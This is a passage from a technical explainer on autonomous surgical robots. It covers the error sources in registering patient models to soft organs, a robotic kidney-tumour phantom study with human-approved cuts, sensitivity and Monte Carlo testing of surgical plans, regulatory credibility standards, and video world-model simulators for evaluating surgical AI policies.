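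Errors in stiffness do not always matter. If the simulation moves part of the surface of a uniform organ by a known distance, and gravity is negligible, doubling the organ's stiffness doubles the forces but leaves its final shape unchanged. A difference in stiffness between the tumour and the kidney does change the shape, as does a mistake about where the organ is attached. In a kidney operation, the attachments change as the surgeon frees the organ from the surrounding fat.

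### Aligning the model with the patient

During the operation, a depth camera measures the distance to many points on the visible surface. These points form a point cloud, and registration fits the patient model to it. A common method, iterative closest point, pairs each observed point with the nearest point on the model, finds the shift and rotation that bring the paired points closest together, and repeats. This is rigid registration because the model keeps its shape, whereas deformable registration also bends the model.

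In keyhole surgery on soft organs, the expected error is around 10 mm for rigid registration and about 6 mm for deformable registration, according to *In vivo estimation of target registration errors during augmented reality laparoscopic surgery*. Even the smaller error is about as large as the whole 6 mm margin that Kilmer and colleagues planned around kidney tumours.

More recent work has reduced the error, but not reliably. *MeiBRD* (Meisenzahl, Heiselman and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on liver phantoms, using measurements from only part of the organ, including 15–25% of its surface. The average error was about 14 mm for rigid registration, which does not bend the model, and 7 mm for a linear elastic model. A neural network trained to predict the deformation directly had an error of 3.6 mm on cases similar to its training data, but 14.4 mm on a liver shape it had not seen, slightly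 worse than rigid registration. The paper's own method uses a network to correct the elastic model's prediction. Its error was 3.6 mm on cases similar to its training data and 6.2 mm on a new shape.

The hybrid performed better because the elastic model doesn't depend on the training data, which left less room for network error. But the experiment included only three liver shapes, and the elastic model's error grew quickly with distance from the measured points, which is a problem when a tumour lies deep in an organ.

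Another problem is that a partial view of a smooth organ may fit the model equally well in several positions. Kilmer and colleagues found that they could slide much of a point cloud along the kidney's surface with hardly any change in the quality of the fit. In *Landmark-Free and Scale-Blind Multi-View Registration*, Feng, Loza-Galindo and colleagues (2026) compute several candidate alignments by different methods and treat a large disagreement between them as a warning. Combining three views and choosing among candidates raised the share of accurate alignments on synthetic livers from 38.4% to 77%. The true alignment was unknown for their recordings from five real patients, so they could check only how well the surfaces matched, and a good surface match does not prove that the tumour underneath is in the right place.

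The robot's own positioning adds a further error. Henrich, Mathis-Ullrich and Scheikl (2024), in *LUDO*, used an industrial arm that could return to the same spot within 0.1 mm. Before they calibrated it with tracking cameras, it missed new positions specified in coordinates by 5.5 mm on average and by as much as 8.8 mm.

If the errors from different stages are independent, their standard deviations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose segmentation contributes 2 mm, the mesh 1 mm, registration 3 mm and the robot 1 mm. The total is √(4 + 1 + 9 + 1) ≈ 3.9 mm. Removing the mesh and robot errors would reduce it only to 3.6 mm, so a team gains most by working on the largest error. Biases in the same direction add directly, so if all four stages had biases of these sizes in the same direction, the cut would be 7 mm out of place.

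### Inferring a hidden tumour from the visible surface

Most registration methods fail once an organ is cut, because they assume that it stays in one piece. A September 2026 kidney study by Kilmer and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and partner institutions instead used an occupancy network. This neural network takes a point cloud and the coordinates of any point in space, and returns the probability that the point lies in the tumour, the margin, the rest of the kidney or outside the kidney. The software queries many points to build a complete three-dimensional picture, including parts the camera cannot see.

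Kilmer and colleagues took the network design from LUDO, an earlier study in which Henrich and colleagues used it to guide a needle into 17 mm targets hidden inside soft silicone phantoms. In that study, 98.9% of the punctures succeeded. The network can locate hidden targets because it learns in advance the shape of one object and how that object can deform. Dents and bulges on the object's surface then narrow down where its internal parts could have moved.

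For the kidney, it also had to learn what a partly cut organ looks like. Kilmer and colleagues produced the training data for each patient as follows:

1. They built meshes of the kidney and tumour from the CT scan and added a 6 mm margin around the tumour.
2. They separated part of the margin from the kidney along a randomly tilted plane, as if the robot had already made some of its cuts. They roughened the cut surface by up to about 4 mm to imitate imperfect cutting.
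3. A finite-element simulation in SOFA lifted the tumour as the robot's vacuum gripper would, and saved the resulting shapes. This gave 10,072 simulated deformations per patient.
4. A virtual camera viewed these shapes from random angles with parts of the kidney hidden. Each of 50,000 training examples paired the visible points with the correct labels for points throughout the organ.

The software roughened only the surface already cut and left the uncut part of the margin in its planned position. The network therefore learned to mark the right path for the next cut even when the previous cut was crooked. A second, simpler network guided the first incision around the tumour, before any deep cutting.

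To test the networks, the team cut phantom kidneys by hand inside a CT scanner and compared the predictions with the scans. Over 16 stages of deep cutting, the predicted centre of the tumour was on average 2.1 mm from its true position. Assuming the tumour moved rigidly with the gripper gave an error of 6.3 mm.

Much of the remaining error came from the difference between simulation and reality. For one patient's kidney, the error was 0.9 mm on new simulated cases but 2.1 mm on the phantom. One cause was that suction had drawn the top of the tumour into the gripper's cup, an effect visible in the scans but not included in the simulation.

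The planned cutting surface was on average 0.8 mm too far from the tumour, which is the safer direction. But the bias varied between patients. For one patient's kidney, the surface was on average 2.3 mm too far away, and for another it was 1.6 mm too close.

The network also depended on a clean point cloud. Another network first outlined the kidney in the camera image, and the software trimmed a few pixels from the outline's edge, where depth readings are unreliable. Without this trimming, the average error in the tumour's position rose from 2.1 to 13.2 mm.

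### The kidney tumour experiment

The phantoms were made of hydrogel, a water-based gel that conducts electricity, so an electrosurgical needle can cut it like tissue. Kilmer and colleagues cast them in moulds printed from four patients' scans. The researchers imitated open surgery, where the surgeon exposes the kidney through a large incision, which avoided the cramped space and narrow view of keyhole surgery. One robot arm carried the needle and the depth camera, and the other held the tumour with the vacuum gripper.

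The robot first cut a ring around the tumour. It then cut underneath in parallel slices 3 mm apart, while the gripper gradually lifted the tumour away. Before each cut, the robot captured a new point cloud, updated the model and displayed the planned path. A human supervisor then approved or rejected the path. If the supervisor rejected it, the robot captured the scene again and made a new plan.

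The software limited the needle to 2 mm per second in tissue, 5 mm per second near tissue and 60 mm per second in free space. At 2 mm per second, the supervisor had about three seconds to react before the needle could cross a 6 mm margin. The supervisor could stop the arms from the computer, and an assistant could unplug the needle's power supply.

Kilmer and colleagues compared this system with a version that used a single point cloud taken at the start of the operation. After the ring cut, that version treated the tumour and margin as moving with the gripper without changing shape. An experienced kidney surgeon also operated on one phantom of each patient's kidney, using hand-held instruments.

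| | Robot with repeated updating | Robot with one initial view | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours removed with negative margins | 8 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Average margin | 6.4 mm | 3.8 mm | 4.3 mm |
| Smallest margin, averaged over tumours | 2.2 mm | None (tumour punctured) | 0.6 mm |
| Average kidney tissue removed | 11.6 cm³ | 7.4 cm³ | 5.2 cm³ |
| Average time | 12 min 2 s | 6 min 31 s | 3 min 46 s |

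The robot made 77 cuts without entering a tumour when it updated its model repeatedly. When it used only one view, it punctured three tumours, and the supervisor stopped the fourth operation when the needle came too close to the gripper. According to the researchers, the margin stretched as the gripper pulled, so the robot cut closer to the tumour than it had calculated.

This is good evidence that a surgical robot cannot treat a soft tumour as a rigid object. It is weaker evidence for the value of updating, because the two versions differed in more than one way. The single-view robot had no simulation of stretching during the deep cuts, and its supervisor could not request new plans. Kilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a wide enough planned margin would have let it succeed, though the team would have had to predict the right allowance for each patient beforehand. A fairer comparison would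 have used a single-view robot that simulated the stretching in advance.

### How much the supervisor contributed

The supervisor asked for a new plan 20 times during the eight successful operations. The robot carried out 77 cuts, so the supervisor turned down about one proposed plan in five. One operation needed eight new plans, while two needed none. The supervisor usually asked for a new plan because the software had mistaken some of the background for kidney, so the on-screen model did not match the real organ.

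Nobody knows how many of the rejected plans would have cut into a tumour, and some might have been harmless. But stray points like these produced the 13 mm average error in the trimming test, more than twice the planned margin. The team also had to reattach the gripper by hand three times, all on the tumour with the smallest contact area. The robot therefore achieved its perfect score with human help, and the experiment gives no success rate for the robot alone.

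Kilmer and colleagues suggest that the network's uncertainty could trigger new plans automatically. Henrich and colleagues had calculated this uncertainty from the entropy of the label probabilities, H = −Σ p log p, which is highest when the network gives every label the same probability and zero when it gives one label a probability of 1. They also tried running the network 30 times with random parts switched off and averaging the results. Either measure might flag a point cloud that the network has trouble labelling, but a network can also assign a high probability to the wrong label. The kidney experiment did not test whether entropy would have identified the plans that the supervisor rejected.

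### What the robot's success cost

The robot removed more than twice as much kidney tissue as the surgeon, probably mostly because their instructions differed. The robot had a fixed target margin of 6 mm around the tumour, while the surgeon had no set margin and operated as on a real patient. The surgeon cut within 1 mm of the tumour in every operation, which saved tissue but left little room for error. The robot's margin averaged 2.2 mm at its thinnest point, where errors had reduced the planned margin by almost two-thirds.

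The robot also took three times as long, and in a patient the kidney may be without blood for much of that time. The delay came from swinging the arm back and forth between its imaging and cutting positions, and a separate arm for the camera could remove much of it. Capturing the point cloud, outlining the kidney and running the network took only about a third of a second in total.

Eight successes do not show that the robot is as safe as a surgeon. Kilmer and colleagues cite a 5.5% rate of positive margins in real operations of this type. A system with that failure rate would succeed eight times in a row about 64% of the time, and one that failed in 31% of operations would still do so about 5% of the time. The 77 cuts are not 77 independent trials, because each cut affects the next. The researchers themselves say that the comparison does not establish equivalence to the surgeon.

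### What the phantoms left out

The phantoms had no blood flow or breathing motion. Breathing would be a serious problem for this design because the robot updates its model before a cut but not during it. A 30 mm cut at 2 mm per second takes 15 seconds, long enough for several breaths, and the measurements by Yamashita and colleagues suggest that an unrestrained kidney could move by more than the margin with each breath. The processing is fast enough to follow this movement, but the camera would need a clear view while the needle was cutting.

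In a test on one phantom, the spread in predictions of the tumour's centre rose from 0.5 mm to 0.8 mm with fake blood in view and to 1.9 mm with instruments in view. The test used only four point clouds and did not include active bleeding, which the robot would also have to pause to control.

The phantoms also could not reveal segmentation errors. If the software had drawn a patient's tumour 2 mm too small, the moulded tumour would have had the same error, and the robot would have removed it successfully. In the patient, the same plan would have left 2 mm less margin. A real tumour may also have grown since the scan, and the network cannot represent that growth.

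The margin is also harder to measure in real tissue. Kilmer and colleagues scanned each removed specimen and measured from its outer surface to the tumour. But *Marker-free deformable registration and fusion for augmented reality-guided positive margin localization* (2026) notes that specimens change shape after removal because of gravity, drying, handling and the release of tension. A margin measured on the specimen may therefore differ from the one the robot cut.

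Ultrasound shows structures beneath the surface, so it could supply information that a surface camera cannot. *Robotic Ultrasound Makes CBCT Alive* (2026) describes a system that uses images from a robot-held ultrasound probe to estimate tissue movement and update the slices of an earlier X-ray scan in real time. In kidney surgery, though, surgeons mostly use ultrasound before they start cutting. After that, swapping instruments takes time while the artery is clamped, and each cut lets in air, which blocks the sound waves.

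### Why bone is easier to check

A robot that mills bone can use a much simpler patient model if it measures the remaining uncertainty as it works. *Autonomous Precision Milling of Biological Structures via Generic Anatomical Priors* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that cuts small windows in the skulls of live mice without scanning each animal first. The skull is 0.27–0.51 mm thick, with a fragile membrane directly underneath. The method divides the problem into three uncertainties and reduces each one differently.

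Geometric uncertainty is uncertainty about where the bone's surface lies. The robot starts from an average skull based on 30 mice and aligns it with the individual animal using landmarks such as the seams between the skull bones. It then touches the surface at eight points to correct the camera's measurements. In a separate test, touching the surface reduced the average depth error from 0.198 to 0.037 mm.

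The right milling depth is uncertain because bone thickness varies between mice. The robot mills to the average thickness minus a safety allowance, which the researchers scale to that variation, rather than measuring each animal's bone in advance.

Boundary uncertainty concerns whether the drill has broken through at a given spot. The robot stops the drill and presses gently on the piece of bone it is cutting free, at several places around the edge. Where bone still supports the piece, the stiffness stays constant as the robot presses. Where the support has gone, the stiffness falls. For each place, the robot calculates

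Γ = 1 − K_end / K_start,

where K_start and K_end are the stiffness at the beginning and end of the press. A value near 0 means that the bone is intact, and a larger value means that it has lost support. The robot mills a little deeper only where the bone is intact, then presses again. It finishes when the average of Γ is high enough and the values around the edge are consistent.

Zhao and colleagues first tested the method on chicken eggs, where the robot had to cut a window in the shell without tearing the membrane inside. It succeeded with all 20 eggs. Milling to a fixed depth, based on average shell thickness, succeeded with five of 20, tore the membrane in six and failed to cut through in nine. The checks lengthened the average time from 16.5 to 23.8 minutes.

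The robot then completed all 15 operations on live mice with no visible injury to the membrane under the skull. In ten operations, the surface of the skull bled and the team paused to stop the bleeding. The team clamped the animals' heads because the robot cannot compensate for movement such as breathing.

The pressing test works because the bone gives a mechanical signal as the drill nears the far side, so a mistake about thickness shows up before it does harm. The kidney gives no such signal at the planned cut. The outer edge of a 6 mm margin runs through ordinary kidney tissue and exists only in the patient model, so nothing the needle touches there can show that the model is wrong. A robot would have to detect the tumour itself from a few millimetres away, which Kilmer and colleagues propose to try with ultrasound and by pressing on the tissue.

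## Testing the assumptions a plan depends on

Since cutting into the kidney won't reveal a wrong patient model, the team has to look for mistakes beforehand, by changing what the plan takes for granted and simulating the operation again. The test has five steps:

1. List the assumptions. For a kidney tumour, these include the tumour's position, the stiffness of the tissue, the course of the arteries, the accuracy of the instrument, and whether the clamp will stop all the blood flowing to the tumour.
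2. Give each assumption a plausible range, based on measurements where possible.
3. Change the simulated patient or instrument within that range, keep the planned cut the same, and run the simulation.
4. Record which changes break a safety limit.
5. Accept the plan, change it, measure again, or leave the step to the surgeon.

The team should keep the planned cut the same when they move the tumour in the simulation. If the software makes a new plan for each position, every plan will look safe, because the planner is using information it won't have in the operating room. If the robot will update its model during surgery, the team should also simulate the camera and its errors.

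### Choosing realistic ranges

Doctors can estimate a kidney's stiffness by measuring how fast a vibration travels through it, since vibrations travel faster in stiffer tissue. *Data on renal cortical elasticity using dynamic shear wave elastography* (Oraon, Toppo and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from 289 healthy adults. The average speed in the right kidney was 1.53 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 0.196. Stiffness rises with the square of the speed, so speeds within two standard deviations of the average correspond to about 0.55 to 1.6 times the typical stiffness.

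Disease widens the range of stiffness. In *Shear wave elastography in chronic kidney disease*, Samir, Allegretti and colleagues (2015) found a median stiffness of 9.4 kilopascals in 25 patients with chronic kidney disease and 4.4 in 20 healthy people. The average speed that Oraon and colleagues measured in healthy people converts to about 7 kilopascals, so even the two healthy groups differ a lot, perhaps partly because of the equipment. A range from half to double the assumed value therefore seems reasonable.

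Some assumptions depend on each other. According to *The expanding role of ultrasound in acute kidney injury*, the kidney's stiffness changes with its blood pressure, swelling and congestion in its veins. Clamping the kidney's artery changes that blood pressure at once, so a simulation that varies the blood supply should vary the stiffness with it.

The team also has to choose which quantity to vary in the simulation. *Digital 3D Technology in Pediatric Surgical Oncology* points out that a small error in the angle of the patient model has more effect further from the axis of rotation. An error of 3° moves a tumour 60 mm from the axis by about 3 mm. Shifting the whole kidney by a millimetre or two would not reproduce this error.

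### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The robot plans to cut 6 mm from the tumour while a gripper pulls the tissue. The pull stretches the margin by 20%, and the margin becomes thinner again when the gripper lets go. A simple formula can stand in for a full simulation:

m = (6 − e − b) / (1 + s)

Here m is the final margin in millimetres, e is how much closer the tumour is to the cut than expected, b is how far the blade strays towards the tumour, and s is the stretch. If everything goes as expected, m is 6/1.2 = 5 mm. Tissue that is half as stiff stretches twice as much, so s becomes 0.4.

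The plan requires the margin to be at least 1 mm and the cut to stay at least 2 mm from the nearest branch of the artery. The scan shows that branch 3 mm from the cut.

| Assumption | Range tested | Smallest margin | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument accuracy | Blade up to 1 mm off its path | 4.2 mm | Accept |
| Tissue stiffness | Half to double the assumed value | 4.3 mm | Accept |
| Tumour position | Up to 5 mm closer to the cut | 0.8 mm (too thin) | Take an ultrasound image |
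| Artery position | Branch up to 2 mm closer to the cut | 5.0 mm, but the cut passes 1 mm from the artery | Change the plan: cut 1 mm closer to the tumour on that side |
| Blood supply | A second artery may still feed the tumour after clamping | Unknown, because bleeding would hide the cut from the camera | Leave the cut to the surgeon unless a test shows that the flow has stopped |

Suppose an ultrasound image reduces the possible error in the tumour's position from 5 mm to 3 mm, and the planner moves the cut 1 mm closer to the tumour to protect the artery, leaving a planned distance of 5 mm on that side. If the tumour is 3 mm closer than expected, the margin is 1.7 mm. If only the blade strays, it is 3.3 mm, and if only the tissue is soft, it is 3.6 mm. All three margins are acceptable.

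But if the tumour is 3 mm closer and the blade also strays by 1 mm, the margin is only 0.8 mm. The original 6 mm plan would have withstood this combination, but fixing the problem with the artery used up the spare margin. The team therefore has to repeat every test after each change to the plan.

### Errors that occur together

The table shows a one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis. This method takes only a few simulations, and a surgeon can follow the result easily, but it doesn't test combinations of errors. Kilmer and colleagues used a similar test on their kidney-cutting robot. They varied only the camera's angle, by up to 35° in each direction, and simulated 400 views of one phantom. The average error in the tumour's position was 1.9 mm, compared with 2.1 mm from the real, fixed camera. So an unusual angle does little harm by itself, but the test can't show what would happen if an instrument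 also blocked part of the view.

Monte Carlo sampling tests the assumptions in combination by drawing a random value for each one, running the simulation, and repeating this many times. The share of runs that break a limit estimates the risk. For the revised plan, suppose the errors in the tumour's position and the blade's path have standard deviations of 1.5 mm and 0.5 mm, and the tissue's stiffness is between half and double the assumed value about 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and unbiased, the margin falls below 1 mm in about 0.8% of operations.

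With 100 runs, the team would have a 43% chance of seeing no failures. With 10,000 runs, the estimate would usually fall within 0.1 percentage points of the right answer. Doing that many runs is practical before surgery but would be far too slow while the artery is clamped. Kilmer and colleagues needed about 1.7 hours on a desktop computer to simulate roughly 10,000 deformations of one patient's kidney and turn them into training data.

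Running more simulations does not correct wrong assumptions about the errors. If one badly calibrated camera caused both the tumour error and the blade error, the two would rise and fall together, and the risk would be about 3% instead of 0.8%. The team therefore still has to compare the estimated risk with real outcomes.

Variance-based sensitivity analysis measures how much each assumption contributes to the spread of results. The usual measure is the Sobol index,

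Sᵢ = Var(E[m | Xᵢ]) / Var(m).

To calculate it, the software fixes one assumption Xᵢ at some value and averages the margin over all the others. It repeats this for other values of Xᵢ, then divides the variance of these averages by the total variance of the margin. In the example, the tumour's position accounts for about 87% of the variance, the blade for 10% and the stiffness for 3%. Better ultrasound would therefore help far more than a more precise robot arm. A related measure, the total index, also includes the effects an assumption has in combination with others.

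The ranking can change depending on which quantity is being predicted. *ADEPT* (2024) calculated total indices for the elastic properties of heart valves, and the properties that most affected the predicted strain differed from those that most affected the valve's shape. In the kidney example, stiffness has little effect on the margin but could greatly affect the force on an artery.

A variance-based analysis can also make a rare danger look unimportant. If one patient in 100 has a second artery that the plan ignores, that artery will add little to the overall spread of outcomes, even though it could cause the worst bleeding.

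Deliberate failure search looks for such dangers directly, using an optimisation program to search for the most likely combination of errors that breaks a limit instead of sampling at random. In the example, it would find a tumour 3.4 mm closer than expected and a blade 0.4 mm off its path, with almost normal stretching. The team would then know what to check before the cut. The search can find a one-in-a-million failure without running millions of simulations.

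The search for failures in simulation does not estimate the total risk. It may keep finding one kind of failure and miss another, and a plan may still be unsafe even if the search finds nothing. It may also find failures that are caused by a flaw in the simulator and could never occur in a patient, so an engineer has to check each result.

### Arteries missing from the model

These methods can vary only what the model includes. The team can add a hypothetical second artery to it, but only if someone thinks of that possibility.

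Kidney arteries vary more than in the textbook description. Amparore, Piramide and colleagues (2023), in *New Generation of 3D Virtual Models with Perfusional Zones*, built models from the CT scans of 80 patients who were about to have a kidney tumour removed. The software divided the kidney into zones by assigning each small block of tissue to the nearest artery. The traditional description has five zones, but these patients had between four and 13. If an artery is too small to appear on the scan, the software assigns its tissue to a neighbouring artery, and the surgeon may clamp the wrong one.

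Amparore and colleagues checked their predictions during the operations. In 61 patients, the surgeon clamped only the branches that fed the area around the tumour, then injected a dye that glows under near-infrared light wherever blood still flows. The researchers laid the predicted zones over images from the surgical camera and compared the areas. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

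This is strong evidence that the method works on average, though a single experienced surgeon performed all the operations and the comparison used flat images of the surface. Surgeons also need to know how often the prediction fails for individual patients. Vangeneugden, Vermijs and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical trial protocol of PODRACING*, cite an earlier validation of a similar tool, which was accurate enough for planning in 92% of patients and fell short in about one in 12. They warn that choosing the wrong arteries can cause heavy bleeding or lead the surgeon to expose arteries for no benefit.

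PODRACING is a randomised trial in five Belgian hospitals, with a planned 235 patients. Surgeons plan half of the operations with a 3D perfusion zone model and the CT scan, and the other half with the scan alone. The trial mainly measures how often surgeons plan to clamp selected branches and then do so as planned. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected this in 73.4% of cases planned with the scan alone. Interim results, presented in May 2026 as *3D perfusion zone models* (2026), showed more frequent and more accurate selective clamping with the zone models.

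### Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification

All of these tests depend on the simulator, which engineers judge by three activities. *Credibility assessment of patient-specific computational modeling using patient-specific cardiac modeling* (Galappaththige, Gray and colleagues, 2022) defines these activities for models of individual patients.

Verification checks that the software solves its equations correctly, and it needs no patient data. An engineer looks for programming errors and estimates the numerical error, for example by rerunning the kidney simulation with smaller tetrahedra to see whether the margin changes.

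Validation compares the simulation with real-world data, such as a CT scan of a kidney that a surgeon has cut. Software can pass verification because it solves its equations correctly, but fail validation because those equations don't describe the real world accurately.

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how uncertain the inputs are and how uncertain they make the result. The Monte Carlo test of the kidney plan is one example.

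Models of individual patients need extra care because developers rarely measure every input in each patient and usually fill the gaps with population averages. Galappaththige and colleagues therefore ask whether the result would change if a patient differed from the average. They also distinguish between a study on a group of simulated patients, where errors for individual patients may not affect the overall conclusion, and a clinical tool, where one such error could harm the patient.

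### How much evidence is enough

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published the main standard for judging medical simulations, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling Through Verification and Validation* (2018), usually called V&V 40. The FDA built on it in its final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). Under both, a company starts by stating the exact question that the model will help to answer and how it will use the model. It then rates the risk on two scales:

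- Model influence is how much the decision depends on the model rather than on other evidence.
- Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do.

Higher risk requires more evidence. The FDA illustrated this in its 2024 webinar on the guidance with the number of physical samples in a validation experiment. A company might test one sample, several, or enough for a statistical conclusion, and should choose according to the risk.

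A kidney simulation has moderate influence on a decision if a surgeon uses it alongside ultrasound and can ignore it. If a robot chooses its cut from the simulation alone, the influence is as high as it can be. A wrong cut is equally serious in both cases. Finn Donaldson, an FDA official on the webinar panel, similarly said that devices consisting mainly of a model generally have higher influence, so the agency may expect more evidence for them.

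The framework has two weaknesses for AI surgery. It gives no numerical threshold, and the FDA's panel acknowledged that deciding how much evidence is enough can be subjective. It also covers only models based on physical principles, not standalone machine learning. Kilmer and colleagues built a hybrid by training a neural network on a physics simulation. For hybrids, the FDA advises assessing the two parts separately as far as possible and consulting the agency early. But a sound simulator and a sound network could still fail together, for example if the camera produces a point cloud unlike anything in the simulated training data.

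ASME has since published a worked example, *VVUQ 40.1* (2026), about finding the worst-case size of a knee implant part for fatigue testing. A manufacturer can test such parts on a machine until they break, which isn't possible with a patient's kidney.

### Comparing simulations with real operations

*Multiscale Mechano-Biological Finite Element Modelling of Oncoplastic Breast Surgery* compared predicted breast shapes with surface scans of four patients, taken 6 to 12 months after surgery. The average distance between the predicted and actual surfaces was 2.8 to 4.1 mm, depending on the patient. But 5% of the surface was off by at least 7.6 mm in the best case and 10.6 mm in the worst.

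An average error of 3 mm may be good enough to predict how a breast will look, but it would be less reassuring for a tumour margin, where the thinnest point matters most. The researchers also lined up the two surfaces before measuring the distance between them, which removes any error in overall position. In surgery, that error would still matter because it could make a robot cut in the wrong place.

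Bone is again easier to simulate. *A population-specific material model for sagittal craniosynostosis to predict surgical shape outcomes* tested a simulation of surgery on babies whose skull bones had fused too early. Surgeons treat this by cutting out a strip of bone and inserting springs that slowly widen the skull. In eight of nine patients, more than 80% of the predicted surface was within 2 mm of the scan taken after the operation.

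### When the planner and the simulator share a mistake

A simulator can't expose a false assumption that it shares with the planner, such as a CT outline that makes the tumour too small, unless someone includes that error in the range of conditions simulated.

Antúnez Sáenz, Alberdi Aramendi and colleagues (2025) later studied the same skull operation in *A combined machine learning and finite element modelling tool*. They wanted to predict its results quickly and without a CT scan, so they simulated 2,356 operations on models of 30 babies' heads and trained a machine-learning model on them. On simulated operations held back from training, the model reached an R² of 0.95, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

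The held-back operations came from the same simulator as the training data, and probably from the same 30 babies. Every simulated skull had the same average thickness, for example, so the score of 0.95 could not show whether this simplification mattered. Testing that requires real patients, so the researchers used photographs of 13 other babies, taken before surgery and three weeks after it. They had to scale the later photographs down to remove the effect of growth, so this comparison is imperfect too.

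Kilmer and colleagues' experiment has a milder version of this problem. They took their simulator's tissue properties and their recipe for the phantoms from the same research group. The phantoms therefore probably behaved much as the simulator predicted, and the experiment did little to show what would happen with an unusually stiff kidney. Their CT scans did reveal the missing suction effect, because the scanner's measurements did not depend on the simulator.

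The best reply to the objection is therefore to test the critical assumption with a separate measurement. The dye test does this for the blood supply, because the dye follows the patient's real arteries, including any that the scan missed. But the dye's light passes through only a few millimetres of tissue, so the test may not reveal an artery that feeds the deep side of a tumour. For the tumour's position, Kilmer and colleagues propose comparing the network's prediction with ultrasound or fluorescence images and showing the surgeon any mismatch.

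A second model can also help test assumptions, but only if it can make different mistakes. *BioDeformUNet* is a neural network trained to imitate an established physics-based model of how the liver deforms. Their estimates of tumour position differed by only 1.84 mm on average. But when the researchers checked both against anatomical landmarks, the network was off by 3.31 mm on average and the physics model by 3.23 mm. Because the network had learned from the physics model, their agreement made both look more accurate than they were.

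Even a new measurement may not be fully independent of the model it is meant to check. If the software uses the same badly calibrated camera to position both the ultrasound image and the patient model, both can show the tumour in the same wrong place. A better check would be to track the ultrasound probe with a separate system, or to have the surgeon touch a visible landmark with the instrument and see whether the model shows the instrument's tip at that landmark.

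## Using video simulators to test surgical AI

A learned policy chooses its next movement from camera images, so testing one in simulation requires realistic images as well as realistic tissue. In a physics-based simulator, wet surfaces, smoke and thread are laborious to reproduce, and someone has to specify the properties of every material. A video simulator avoids this work by using a generative neural network, also called a world model, to predict future camera images from the current image and the robot's planned movements.

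### From one image to a video

Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, a video simulator for the dVRK from NVIDIA, Johns Hopkins and Stanford, works in short blocks:

1. The policy receives a camera image and outputs its next movements, which specify how each instrument should shift and turn and how wide its jaws should open.
2. The simulator takes the same image and the next 12 movements, and generates 12 new images covering 1.2 seconds.
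3. The policy receives the last generated image and outputs more movements. The cycle repeats until the time limit.

The network begins each block with random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the starting image and the movements. It learned this from recordings that pair video with the robot's movements. The developers started with a general video model and trained one version on about 13 hours of suturing practice and another on about 18 hours of surgery on pig gallbladders.

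Unlike a finite-element simulation, a video simulator has no mesh and solves no equations of mechanics, so its output is not guaranteed to obey physics. Because the output is only pixels, a surgeon cannot read from it the force on an artery or the distance from the blade to a buried tumour.

### Comparing simulated and real success

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* tested three policies, each halfway through training and at the end, for six versions in total. The tasks were picking up a needle, passing it between instruments, pushing it through a practice pad and tying a knot. Each version attempted each task ten times on the real robot. The researchers then gave the simulator the first image from each real attempt and ran the policy from there three times, each with different random noise.

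Two people judged whether each generated video showed a success. A second neural network, trained on 2,310 labelled clips, also judged the videos. It counted a run as a failure if something physically impossible, such as a gripper passing through an object, happened before the task was complete.

Across the 24 combinations of version and task, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.72 with the human judges and 0.76 with the automatic one, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. But the simulator overestimated success rates by an average of 14 percentage points with the human judges and 15 with the automatic one. In some videos, the needle snapped into a misaligned gripper. The opposite error, where a needle fell out of a perfect grasp, was less common.

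Much of this overestimation comes from the training data. A simulator trained only on successful attempts overestimated success by about 33 points, and adding recordings of failures reduced the error to 14.

The team also tested a single-camera version of SRT-H on pig gallbladders, with three trials each of placing the first clip, placing the third clip and cutting the duct. This version succeeded in eight of nine trials in simulation and seven of nine on the real robot. Nine trials are too few to conclude much, and the simulator and the robot may have failed on different specimens even though their totals were similar.

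### A simulator that responds live

*NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams* (Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator fast enough for a person to operate. It accepts movements from a keyboard, a virtual-reality headset, the console of a Versius robot or a learned policy.

They started with Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator, a network trained on the surgical recordings in *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026), which cover nine types of robot and about 22 million images. They then trained it further on about a million images of dVRK suturing, including failures. The retrained network needed 35 rounds of noise removal per block, so they trained a faster network to imitate it in two rounds. The faster network generates 12 images in 74 milliseconds, or about 160 per second, on a single workstation graphics card. Processing, sending and displaying the images adds about 82 milliseconds.

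One test of its response to commands replayed the recorded movements from 12 suturing episodes that the network had not been trained on, and compared the generated video with the real video. A standard measure of visible difference was 0.086 for the slow network and 0.121 for the fast one. This measure covers the whole picture, most of which is background, so a needle tip in the wrong place may barely change it.

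The other test used six policy versions, as in the Cosmos-Surg-dVRK study. The overall correlation with real success was 0.70, but the results for separate tasks were very different:

| Task | Correlation between simulated and real success |
|---|---|
| Pushing the needle through | 0.77 |
| Picking up the needle | 0.67 |
| Tying a knot | −0.24 |
| Passing the needle | −0.39 |

A simulator can score well overall by reproducing the differences in difficulty between tasks, even if it gets the ranking of policies within a task wrong, and developers need that ranking. All four figures are uncertain, though, because with six versions per task, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

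Gamazo Tejero and colleagues link the poor results to thin, overlapping objects. When the thread crosses itself, the fast network may draw false loops, and the slow network does this much less. They advise against using the fast network in place of Cosmos-Surg-dVRK to evaluate delicate two-handed work. They measured only suturing on practice pads and have not yet tested whether the fast network's videos help to train a real robot.

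In *SurgCast*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at whether the instruments follow their commands. In videos from Cosmos-H-Surgical-Simulator, they found recognisable scenes in which the instruments had drifted out of position. Their system first predicts where five points on each instrument will go, then generates the video around those points. On suturing, this raised a score for instrument consistency from 0.65 to 0.79.

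### Tissue that does not respond and errors that build up

*SurgVista* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two common failures of video simulators. In one, an instrument visibly presses on tissue, but the tissue stays still or deforms in a way that does not match the contact. Ordinary training teaches a network to produce likely pixels but does not require each point on the tissue to move consistently from one image to the next.

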